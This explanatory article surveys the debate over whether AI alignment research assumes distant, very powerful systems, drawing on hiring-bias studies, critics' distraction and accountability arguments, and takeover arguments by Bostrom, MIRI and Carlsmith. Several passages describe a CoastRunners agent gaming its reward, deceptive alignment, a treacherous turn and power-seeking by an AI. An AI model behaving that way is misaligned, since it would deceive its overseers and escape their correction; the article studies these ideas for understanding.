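# Does AI value alignment research assume distant, very powerful systems? The near-term and long-term debate

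## What do "value alignment", "near-term" and "long-term" mean in this debate?

Value alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system act according to the values or intentions of the people it serves or affects. Researchers have used the term since the mid-2010s and have disagreed for about as long over which systems it concerns. Critics hold that much alignment research assumes machines far more powerful than any in use, perhaps decades or centuries away, and that this assumption determines which of today's harms get attention. Defenders of this research answer that the problem gets harder as systems become more capable, so someone has to start early. Both sides use "alignment", "near-term" and "long-term" in several senses, which causes some of their disagreement.

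Two cases show the range of problems in this debate. Derek Mobley, a Black job applicant over 40 who has disabilities, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its AI screening tools had rejected him about a hundred times because of his race, age and disabilities. In June 2026 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). The judge did not rule on whether the tools discriminate, and in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* a Workday spokesperson denied the allegations and said that customers keep full control of their hiring. The other case is a hypothetical system that plans better than any human and pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. Such a system could behave well while people could switch it off, then take control once they no longer could.

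Writers on alignment call both a biased hiring tool and a runaway planner alignment failures, though the two seem to have little in common. Christian's popular 2020 book *The Alignment Problem* puts résumé screeners with inherited gender biases under the same heading as potential existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

### Values, optimisers and proxies

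Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides value alignment into a technical part and a normative part. The technical part is how to encode values or principles so that a system reliably does what it ought to do, and the normative part is which values to encode and who has the right to choose them. He lists six things a system might align with: a person's literal instructions, what the person meant by them, the preferences the person's behaviour reveals, the preferences the person would have if rational and well informed, the person's objective interests, and values, meaning what the system morally ought to do, as defined by an individual or a society.

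The choice matters even for mundane software. An employer might tell a hiring tool to find applicants who resemble its best current staff, when it means only that it wants good workers. Its past decisions might reveal a preference for young applicants, in a society that condemns age discrimination. A tool that reproduces those decisions follows the employer's revealed preferences but violates the society's values. Rejected applicants, whom the tool affects but does not serve, count for little under every item on Gabriel's list except the last.

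An optimiser is a system that searches for the actions or outputs that score highest on some objective. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, produces optimisers. Gabriel traces certain long-term safety concerns to this, since a powerful optimiser with an unwanted objective could do serious damage. People can seldom write down everything they care about, so designers usually supply a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in such as clicks in place of what users value. In an experiment Gabriel cites, an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went in circles and kept scoring, but never finished the race.

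The optimiser picks the action with the highest proxy score. That score may closely match how good an action really is for all the actions people normally see, but diverge from it for the action the optimiser picks. Gabriel therefore warns that a proxy can be almost right and still have an optimum that is disastrous by the true objective.

### Three meanings of alignment

Calling something aligned implies a second thing that it agrees with. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, use this point to sort the technical literature. For each use of the word, they ask what is being aligned and to what, and they distinguish three sets of answers.

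| Meaning | What is being aligned | To what |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure on particular tasks | The developer's intentions |
| Social judiciousness | Deployed systems in realistic settings | Some external moral or social standard |
| Takeover avoidance | The optimisation target of a future, very capable system | Targets that do not lead the system to seize control |

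In the task reliability sense, a system is aligned if it does what we want it to do, and misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible. A chatbot that invents a source is misaligned in this sense, and so is a vision model that misdescribes a photograph. OpenAI's researchers used the word this way in their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions. They described models that gave untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers as not aligned with their users.

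Under the standard of social judiciousness, a system is misaligned if its outputs, in the contexts where people deploy it, create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable social trends. A recommender system that maximises clicks exactly as its designers wished meets the standard of task reliability, but it is still socially misaligned if it leaves its users addicted or polarised. Assessing social judiciousness means looking beyond the model, because its effects depend on who uses it, on whom and under what institutions. Jha and colleagues distinguish harms that come from biased or unrepresentative training data from harms that come from powerful or malicious users, since the remedies differ.

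Takeover avoidance belongs to the debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, and about superintelligence, which would far exceed them. In this debate, a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. Researchers who worry about takeover argue that a system's objective may differ from the one its designers specified, and that more power and less interference would help it achieve whatever objective it has. They conclude that a system smarter than its overseers would have an incentive to hide this difference until nobody could correct it, a scenario known as deceptive alignment. No generally superhuman system exists to test, so they often study the apparent goals or preferences of current models as a stand-in.

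Training can make a hiring model better aligned in one of these senses and worse in another, so a developer and a discrimination auditor could truthfully disagree about whether it had improved. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, gave 29 language models generated candidate profiles covering 177 occupations. They also compared ten pairs of models with the same architecture, before and after the further training that adapts a model to human norms and preferences, which developers commonly call alignment. That training increased the weight the models put on every qualification by 235% to 352%, so it worked by the standard of task reliability. It also increased the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. Overall, the models with this training selected disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical applicants, while favouring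 women by 13% and Black candidates by 8%. The disability penalty is much smaller than the 41% shortfall in positive responses that earlier experiments found among human employers.

Such bias can favour different groups in different models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of fourteen language models, found that the only one from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points. The later models showed either no racial gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black applicants. These results come from simulated decisions, so they do not show how any employer's system treated real applicants, but they make it unsafe to assume that a screening tool disadvantages the same groups that human employers have.

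Takeover avoidance is the earliest of the three meanings. Jha and colleagues find the first uses of "alignment" in work on highly advanced future systems, and date the noun phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016, in writings on the same subject by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Jessica Taylor, Paul Christiano and others. Academics and industry researchers adopted the term in the following years and broadened its meaning. The underlying worry is older. Alan Turing speculated in 1951 about thinking machines taking control, and in 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that we had better be sure that the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire. The critics are therefore right about where the vocabulary came from, but this history is weak evidence about current research, since much of what is now called alignment is work on task reliability in products already on sale. Jha and colleagues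 also argue that the three aims can conflict, so a reader learns little from the word "alignment" in a paper unless the author says which aim is meant.

### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

The labels for time are no tidier. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, collected definitions from the literature and found that even a single author could switch standards partway. A 2017 career guide by Miles Brundage, for example, defined near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today", which is a matter of dates, and long-term issues as those that arise, or get much worse, when AI is much more advanced, which is a matter of technology. Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions on which researchers' priorities differ:

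- capabilities: whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones;
- impacts: whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future;
- certainty: whether to study effects that are relatively well understood or ones that are more speculative;
- extremity: whether to study effects at every scale or to give priority to the largest.

Each of these is a spectrum, and research can fall in the middle. For example, someone could study the next five to ten years of AI in medicine, which is neither immediate nor remote.

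Capabilities and impacts can be drawn as two axes of a chart. A screening tool that wrongly rejects a job applicant this week belongs in the corner for current systems and immediate effects, but it moves along the impacts axis if we follow its consequences for longer. More than 80% of US employers use AI in some capacity in recruiting or screening, according to court filings described by Black Enterprise, and Wang and colleagues found demographic effects in every model family they tested. If such software kept disabled people out of well-paid occupations for a generation, the lost earnings, savings and schooling could still affect their descendants' prospects a hundred years later. This example is conjecture, but Prunkl and Whittlestone think the field neglects such possibilities when it assumes that only advanced AI can have lasting effects. They ask, for instance, whether injustices that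 current algorithms perpetuate might make inequality irreversible, and whether AI that depends on personal data is already changing privacy norms permanently.

Very capable systems can also have early or late effects. The superhuman planner that permanently takes control combines advanced capability with effects that last as long as there is a future. An AI agent far more capable than today's could also be released in three years and put large numbers of office workers out of a job within months, which would combine advanced capability with fairly near-term impacts. Only someone who expects rapid progress would worry about this second case, because the impacts axis measures time from today, not from a system's release.

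Prunkl and Whittlestone also place research groups on the chart. They put the AI Now Institute in New York with work on the immediate impacts of current systems. They describe the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, as focusing on the long-term impacts of systems at all levels of capability. Their own work is mostly on the medium- and long-term impacts of systems that exist or soon will, which they chose because the area had received comparatively little attention.

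Prunkl and Whittlestone treat certainty and extremity as distinct motives for choosing a problem. The two conflict, since a person who wants to prevent the largest harms often has to reason about less certain ones. The AI researcher Andrew Ng appealed to certainty in 2015 when he compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, appealed to extremity in 2016 when it wrote that, other things being equal, it cared more about developments that would affect more people and more deeply. Both positions involve some speculation. Jha and colleagues point out that predicting how a deployed system will change a society already takes more guesswork than measuring how well it performs a task.

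### Capable systems, distant systems and longtermism

Long-range work is research aimed at systems much more capable than those in use when researchers do it. The term refers to capability and does not imply a particular timeline, meaning an estimate of when AI systems of a stated capability will exist. The two are easy to confuse, as a well-known exchange shows. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) had warned that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. Etzioni cited survey data to show that experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, replied that Bostrom did not assume superintelligence was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone, who recount the episode, think Etzioni and Bostrom differed mainly over how important and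 how tractable the problem is today. For a researcher who expects superhuman AI within five years, work on it is both long-range and urgent.

Longtermism is the ethical view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in present decisions. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) summarises the argument that if all lives count equally, future lives count too, and there could be many more of them than there are people alive now. He stresses that this outlook is not fundamentally about AI. Longtermists focus on AI only if they also believe that some AI could change the course of civilisation, and AI competes for their attention with nuclear war and climate change. Those who hold that belief have reason to act even if the change is unlikely or would come decades or centuries from now. Baum (2016) attributed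 the same reasoning to one camp of experts in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, saying that they want action now because the possible catastrophe is so large, however far away the machines may be.

A researcher can accept any one of these positions without the others. Baum describes scientists who study human-level or superhuman AI because they have an intellectual ambition to build it, which requires no theory about future generations. Someone who cares only about people now alive has good reason to study takeover risk if she expects the relevant systems in her lifetime, since those people would be among the victims. A longtermist may spend a career on present systems because she thinks the rules and habits formed around them will last. Someone who believes AGI is a century away may conclude, as Ng does, that there is nothing useful to do about it yet. Critics who object to long timelines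 or to longtermism therefore have to show that a given piece of research depends on the assumption they reject.

The normative question of what to align AI with can also raise concern for future people, whatever the system. If AI should serve human interests, somebody has to decide whether the interests of people not yet born count. Gabriel observes that a system aligned with the preferences of living people would protect future generations only as much as living people care about them, which may not be much for distant generations. He thinks concern for future people is better grounded in their own moral worth.

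Prunkl and Whittlestone divide the remaining disagreements into moral and empirical ones. Some researchers believe that we owe more to people alive today, or to the worst off, and would work on social justice regardless of the forecasts. Others share their opponents' ethics but disagree about facts, such as how fast AI will advance or whether anyone can usefully prepare for it. New evidence can do much more to shift the empirical disagreements than the moral ones.

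### The two communities

People with these different priorities now form two partly separate groups, the AI safety and AI ethics communities. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formation of both fields to the mid-2010s. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writing on existential risk from AGI shaped early AI safety research. AI ethics grew out of older research on the social effects of algorithms, and expanded as deployed systems began to cause documented damage. Its members have concentrated on present harms, meaning those that AI systems and the industry behind them already cause, such as discrimination, misinformation and exploited labour. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, contrast this concern for injustice and tangible harm with AI safety's focus on anticipating risks from new capabilities. A network analysis of over 6,000 papers, *Mind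 the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), found only fragile links between the two fields.

Baum calls the opposing parties "presentists", who want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want it to go to radically transformative AI. He quotes the researcher Kate Crawford, who in 2016 called talk of an AI apocalypse a distraction from problems such as racism and sexism in current systems. This is the distraction argument, that focusing on speculative future risks takes attention, money or talent from present harms. Baum's labels do not match the two communities exactly. His presentists include engineers who build narrow systems and regard the social effects as someone else's job, and his futurists include people who mainly want to build AGI. People also use the names of the fields inconsistently. According to *Measuring the Machine*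 (2026), some count alignment as a third camp and others place it under either safety or ethics.

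## What is the case that alignment research looks too far ahead?

Critics have mostly made the case against long-range alignment work in interviews, open letters and blog posts, and few of them have set out every step. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, noticed that academics had given such arguments little rigorous attention, and rebuilt three of them as premises and conclusions. One of the authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on existential risk, and the paper comes down mostly against the critics. For alignment research in particular, the critics' case has four premises:

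1. Alignment research presumes very powerful optimisers.
2. Such systems are distant or speculative.
3. Work on them displaces work on present harms.
4. Present harms have the stronger claim on us.

The conclusion is that researchers, funders and governments should shift their priorities towards present harms. Without premise 1, the argument would not apply to alignment research, since researchers would already be working on systems in use. Without premise 3, nobody would have to choose between the two kinds of work, since both could grow at once. Premise 2 supports premise 4, because people usually give less weight to a harm that may never happen, but someone could hold premise 4 without premise 2, as a moral view about whom we owe most.

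Few critics defend all four premises. They make at least four different complaints, and a good reply to one can leave the others untouched.

| Complaint | What it relies on | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The work is too speculative | Premises 1 and 2 | Evidence that dangerous systems are near, or that early work pays off anyway |
| The work costs attention, money and talent | Premises 3 and 4 | Evidence that both kinds of work can grow together |
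| The work treats harm as a technical fault in a model | A claim about method, which could hold even if premises 1 to 3 were false | Alignment research that deals with institutions and the people affected |
| Talk of catastrophe helps companies avoid accountability | A version of premise 3 in which regulation and legal liability suffer | Evidence that the warnings bring scrutiny and cost the companies money |

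### Too speculative

Ng's 2015 remark about overpopulation on Mars relies on premise 2. Its two claims are that crowding there is a long way off, because Mars has no inhabitants yet, and that nobody could usefully prepare for it without knowing how people would live there.

Later critics tend to dispute the evidence more than the dates. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* in 2024 that the idea of AI escaping control and destroying humanity was "very unlikely and speculative", as Swoboda and colleagues report. The linguist Emily Bender argues in Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) that current tools have little in common with the thinking, feeling machines of fiction. In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, the AI researcher Sara Hooker asks why the debate centres on a single future event instead of on evidence.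 She recalls that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once thought the company's early language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that GPT-2 now looks quaint. The episode is a fair reason to distrust developers' alarm, though a false alarm about a weak model is weak evidence about the danger of much stronger ones.

Recent warnings also show that a risk can be speculative without being distant, although premise 2 treats the two as the same. On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving the AI company Anthropic, and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*, his colleague Evan Hubinger agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Someone who expects a catastrophe that soon may be badly wrong, but is not worrying about the distant future.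 Critics who answer Coxon and Hubinger therefore have to argue that the danger is speculative, whatever the forecasts for when very capable systems will arrive.

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp 2025), a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, objects to the expected-value calculations behind some long-range priorities. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that ten trillion people could live in the future, and that a research programme lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million. Its expected benefit is ten million lives, more than that of a programme certain to save one million people now. But nobody can measure how much the research lowers the probability, and if the reduction is only one in a billion, the expected benefit falls to ten thousand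 lives and the ranking reverses.

Loi and colleagues say that such calculations give a false sense of certainty, because the probabilities come from polling experts about unprecedented events and, unlike the odds of a coin flip, cannot be checked by repeated trials. They also suspect that the method favours dangers with short, easily modelled causal paths. Human rights violations, for example, might lead to collapse less directly, by eroding democracy and leaving governments unable to cooperate against threats that humanity could have averted. They consider this route about as plausible as AI misalignment and say that longtermists give it far less attention, though they acknowledge that showing a systematic bias would require empirical research.

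Decision theorists routinely work with subjective probabilities, and anyone who plans for an unprecedented event has to, so the source of the probabilities is not a fatal objection. The ease with which the ranking flips is a more serious problem, but only for arguments that count future generations. If Hubinger's estimate were right, the expected loss would exceed 800 million people, counting only those alive today. A critic who rejects that conclusion has to dispute the 10%, as the technology newsletter Big Technology did in September 2026 when it called the risk "completely unquantifiable" and the percentages guesswork. But a risk that nobody can quantify could still be large, and the newsletter also called it unwise to dismiss the fears altogether. Loi and colleagues accept that future people matter and that long-term risks deserve attention, but they object to AGI as the sole focus.

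Other critics accept that AI could be catastrophic but see no need for research on superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. It holds that AI becomes dangerous through reckless design, careless or malicious use, and weak regulation, all of which we already have good reason to correct. If correcting them would also remove the existential risk, separate work on takeover scenarios would add little. Swoboda and colleagues reply that nobody has shown why we cannot do both, and that we may have to study these scenarios to learn which human failings could end in catastrophe. A defender could insist that every route to disaster involves some human failing, but the argument would then be trivially true and would no longer help a funder decide what to support.

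### The cost in attention, money and talent

Kate Crawford developed the distraction argument in 2016 with the law professor Ryan Calo. They argued in *Nature* that fears about AI's future impact were distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems.

The argument reached a much larger public in 2023. On 28 March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter, excerpted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), asked whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outsmart and replace us. Among the research it cited was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Three days later the authors of that paper, who include Bender and the computer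 scientist Timnit Gebru, replied in a statement from the Distributed AI Research Institute, DAIR (2023). They named three harms that were already happening:

- companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to create products that profit a handful of firms;
- synthetic media are multiplying, which reproduces systems of oppression and endangers the supply of reliable information;
- power is concentrating in the hands of a few people, which worsens social inequality.

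They wrote that the letter addressed none of these harms, and that its "hypothetical risks" were the focus of a dangerous ideology, longtermism. The first charge goes too far. Their own statement agreed with the letter's proposal for watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, which bears directly on the second harm. The letter also asked whether we should automate away all the jobs, which is not only a concern for future generations. The complaint is more convincing as one about emphasis, since the recommendations the two sides shared got much less publicity than the talk of powerful digital minds.

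In May 2023 more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton among them. In a response essay, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientists Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan questioned whether avoiding extinction from AI was an urgent priority. They thought the greatest danger came from people who control the technology and use it to accumulate power and wealth.

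People can make this complaint without doubting that AI is powerful. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor who calls AI a "superhuman researcher", made it again in November 2026. In *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026), he said that we should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but that if people panic about AI killing everyone, they will not be able to talk about anything else. Mollick therefore relies on premise 3 but does not need premise 2.

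Loi and colleagues argue that long-range alignment work takes money from research on present harms. They report that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, and that governments, companies and philanthropists jointly back the UK's Alignment Project, which funds research on controlling future systems. These examples show that long-range work attracts funding, but to show that it takes money from research on present harms, a critic would also have to know what the funders would have done otherwise. A donor who cares about extinction might have given the money to pandemic preparedness instead of audits of hiring software.

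Swoboda and colleagues spell out what the distraction argument needs when it is about public debate. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- it lets technology executives dominate discussions of AI policy while they advocate self-regulation;
- it lets companies frame public discussion around future risks;
- it leads politicians to write legislation about future AI.

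A further premise is that these effects, if they exist, distract from harms that AI causes today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms. Increased investment may meet the first condition without meeting the other two. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT excited investors and alarmed safety researchers at the same time. Investors might also have put some of that money into fixing current problems.

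They judge the argument largely unsupported, but this depends on disputed evidence about whether attention is zero-sum. They admit that some trade-offs are real. A team worried about bias might want to spend its time removing toxic and prejudiced material from training data, which some accounts of existential risk would imply is useless. The reconstructed argument also concerns what people say in public, and most technical papers never reach the public. To criticise alignment research itself, a critic has to show either that the papers contribute to the headlines or that the two kinds of research compete directly for the same grants and graduates.

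### Which harms, and why they should come first

Two critics from the technology industry state most explicitly the moral premise that present harms have the stronger claim. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the Stochastic Parrots paper who once oversaw ethical AI research at Google, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, objects to waiting for a threat that also affects the most privileged person in the world. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes her as saying that this amounts to telling low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people that threats to them do not matter until they matter to that person.

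Whittaker's argument is a good one against waiting, but it does not show that extinction matters less, since extinction would also kill the people she wants to protect. Loi and colleagues defend premise 4 differently, by appealing to rights. If benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh the violation of someone's basic rights, then an applicant whom a hiring tool rejects because of a disability is owed a remedy regardless of how many people might live in the future. But a government can respect the applicant's rights and also pay for research on takeover, unless it has too little money or attention for both.

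The list of neglected harms has grown with the technology. Crawford's examples in 2016 were racism and sexism in current systems. The 2023 Stochastic Parrots statement added artists whose work companies use for profit, workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering the outputs of generative systems, and immigrants who face automated border controls. AlgorithmWatch's concerns in 2025 included election misinformation, data centres' water use, and chatbots that manipulate their users emotionally. In autumn 2026 Mollick named the effects on jobs and schools, and Hooker named AI agents with bank accounts and unequal access to the best models. The older harms remain on the list. According to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, Gebru told CNN in late 2026 that talk of future autonomous machines and geopolitical rivalry pushes algorithmic discrimination and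 opaque decisions into the background.

War is the most serious recent addition to this case. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, begins by observing that AI weapons are already killing people while the public debates whether AI will eventually kill everyone. The Nation's article draws on a 2024 investigation in which the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli army had used an AI tool called Lavender to draw up kill lists in Gaza. He also reported that the army had used automated systems to track the people on those lists to their homes and had bombed them there, usually at night and with their families present.

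Deaths on this scale make it harder to present the dispute as one between mild present harms and enormous future ones. They also bring the two sides' concerns closer together. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that "doom" covers several paths to catastrophe, from people using powerful AI as a weapon to systems escaping human control. Both sides therefore list military AI, one as a present harm and the other, in a more extreme form, as an existential risk, and they differ mainly over who controls the weapon.

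### Harm as a fault in the model

If Abraham's account is right, Lavender and the tracking systems harmed people while doing what the army wanted. That would make them aligned in the task reliability sense, and a more reliable version might have killed more efficiently. The Nation complains that fear of runaway machines helps us avoid thinking about machines that work as intended. A broader objection is that alignment researchers look for the fault inside the model when it often lies with the people and institutions around it. This objection doesn't depend on how far away superintelligence is.

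Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested part of this objection in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They collected 576 papers that cite four influential papers on training AI with human feedback, and kept 94 that treat values as a central concern. Researchers in this tradition typically have a model write two answers to the same prompt, ask raters (sometimes language models themselves) which is better, and use the choices in training. Two annotators read each of the 94 papers and answered a fixed set of questions about it. In their count, 79% of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values, 82% used preferences as a substitute for values, and 91% did not mention any specific group whose values the system should follow. These figures are approximate, because pairs of annotators agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values.

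The method captures what a rater likes about an answer, but little about who bears the consequences when somebody uses the model. Smart and colleagues think that the focus on formulas also hides developers' ordinary responsibility for accidents, because what looks like surprising behaviour by a model often results from their decisions about design, data and release. They also describe a commercial effect of alignment claims. The European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to give access to its archives because the company claimed that its training method makes them value-aligned, though nobody independent had evaluated that claim.

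Their study gives less support to premise 1. Only some of the 94 papers present alignment as a step towards superintelligence or as a way to avert catastrophe. Three of the four starting papers are about making language models more helpful, so a sample that began from other papers might well contain more long-range work. In the papers that do look that far ahead, however, the assumption can affect what researchers choose to study. Smart and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Burns and others, who assumed they did not need to solve hard philosophical questions about human values before aligning a superhuman "researcher model" well enough to avoid catastrophe. Critics object to postponing these questions because people who use or live with today's systems need at least provisional answers.

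Jessica Dai argues in *The Artificiality of Alignment* (2023) that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise" and leave long-term harms no better addressed. Her criticism is nearly the opposite of the charge that alignment researchers look too far ahead. If Dai is right, commercial alignment teams neglect both the people AI harms now and the distant dangers they publicly cite to justify their work.

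The objection is weaker when the fault is in the model. For example, developers could try to remove the extra disability penalty that Wang and colleagues found by changing the training that increased it. But changing the training could not settle whether an employer should use the tool at all, or what a rejected applicant may demand. Gabriel's account of value alignment includes a normative part for such questions, so the critics are objecting here to how researchers have used the idea, not to everything it covers.

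### Does talk of extinction protect companies?

The complaint about accountability is the most political of the four. It is that developers can evade accountability when people see alignment as a technical problem and misaligned AI as a threat to human survival. Smart and colleagues cite Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres for this claim. Gebru and Torres also argued in 2024 that seven interlocking ideologies lie behind the race to build AGI, including transhumanism, longtermism and effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do the most good. Globaia sets out this argument in an online guide.

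Critics suggest several ways this could happen. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their Stochastic Parrots co-authors wrote in 2023 that inflated, humanlike descriptions of AI attribute agency to the system, when its builders are the ones accountable. If a chatbot invents a crime and accuses a real person of it, people who think the chatbot has a mind of its own may forget to ask what the company did to prevent it. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says that the public has let the AI industry set the terms of debate, and that journalists covering Coxon's resignation mostly assumed that the people who make the technology know best.

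In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (October 2026), Gebru said that Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei market unreliable systems as superintelligent and lobby for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, used the same phrase about Anthropic but meant nearly the opposite. The Nation reports that he accused the company of frightening politicians into adopting regulations that would protect existing firms from competition. Both accusations could be true of different companies or laws, but critics need to specify which one they mean, because evidence that a company supports binding rules would fit Sacks's accusation and count against Gebru's.

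Loi and colleagues argue that longtermist ethics suits business because it focuses on risks that do not threaten profits. They reason that profits are safe if superintelligence stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. But this overlooks the money that safety research, delayed releases and restrictions on training cost long before any extinction.

The reply to the accountability complaint is that the warnings may be sincere and may hurt the companies. Big Technology argued in September 2026 that many people in Silicon Valley earnestly fear what they are building. It also argued that their warnings were leading politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when OpenAI and Anthropic needed rapid growth to justify their valuations and prepare to sell shares to the public. If the warnings were marketing, it said, they were "a massive failure". Swoboda and colleagues add that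 executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, typically played down their products' dangers. They also cite a complaint to the US financial regulator in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to keep employees from reporting safety risks. A company would have little reason to do that if it wanted to advertise those risks.

It is also easier to believe that people are sincere when they have given something up. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. The signatories of that year's extinction statement included many academics with no product to sell, although the Stochastic Parrots authors had already described academics in the field as "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley". The distraction argument can also suit companies. Swoboda and colleagues quote Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at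 Meta, saying that current problems deserve our full attention and that many predictions about AI are speculative. If a commercial interest discredited a warning, it would also discredit Clegg's reassurance.

This reply refutes the claim that the warnings are merely a sales technique. It is weaker against a claim about their effects, because an executive can be honestly afraid and still prefer rules that his own company writes. Hooker similarly says that calls for a slowdown come from a few large firms that would get to dictate the pace for everyone else. The cost of a slowdown is also debatable. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes sceptics' suspicion that the companies want to slow down because they are spending enormous sums on a race that none of them can win.

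Critics would need cases in which a court or regulator treated a company more leniently because of fears about superintelligence to establish the effect. The lawsuit against Workday is not such a case, because most of it is going ahead and the company has publicly defended itself with a familiar argument about who is responsible for a product.

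## Does the alignment problem depend on very powerful optimisers?

The critics' first premise, that alignment research presumes very powerful optimisers, can be checked against what researchers wrote. Three texts set out much of the case for concern about takeover, and their assumptions differ. The best known, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), examines what might happen after machines surpass human intelligence. In the same year, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that announced it in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, lays out the argument premise by premise.

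| Text | Capability | Planning | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Far beyond the best human minds in practically every field | Long-term strategy in pursuit of a final goal | None needed |
| Soares and Fallenstein | Human-level general intelligence, then superintelligence | Agents that reason about themselves and their successors | "One day", perhaps decades away |
| Carlsmith | Better than the best humans at some tasks that confer power | Plans based on an accurate picture of how to gain and keep power | By 2070, though the main argument needs no date |

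### Bostrom's superintelligence

Bostrom's argument combines claims about goals with a claim about power. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017), a map of the book's central argument, includes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's cognitive abilities are largely independent of its goals. It also includes the premise that a superintelligence could bring any resources on Earth, including people, under its control. Bostrom connects these claims through instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for many of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) retells his example of a system built to make as many paperclips as possible. The system could make more if it turned the whole planet into a factory and if nobody could interfere.

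The orthogonality thesis survives without superhuman ability, since a weak system can also have a bad objective. But a weak system could not get the resources its goal calls for, because its owners would unplug it. Bostrom's answer to people who suggest testing a system first is that an unfriendly system would behave well during tests and turn on people only when they could no longer stop it, which he calls a treacherous turn. This argument would also fail for a weak system, because a treacherous turn requires the system to understand that people are testing it and foresee what they will do with the results.

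Instrumental convergence requires planning, because a system that does not look ahead has no reason to acquire resources it might need later. Burden and colleagues point out that humans, the most generally intelligent species we know of, do not obviously choose their actions to maximise anything. A system could therefore have human-level ability without the single-minded planning that the paperclip example requires.

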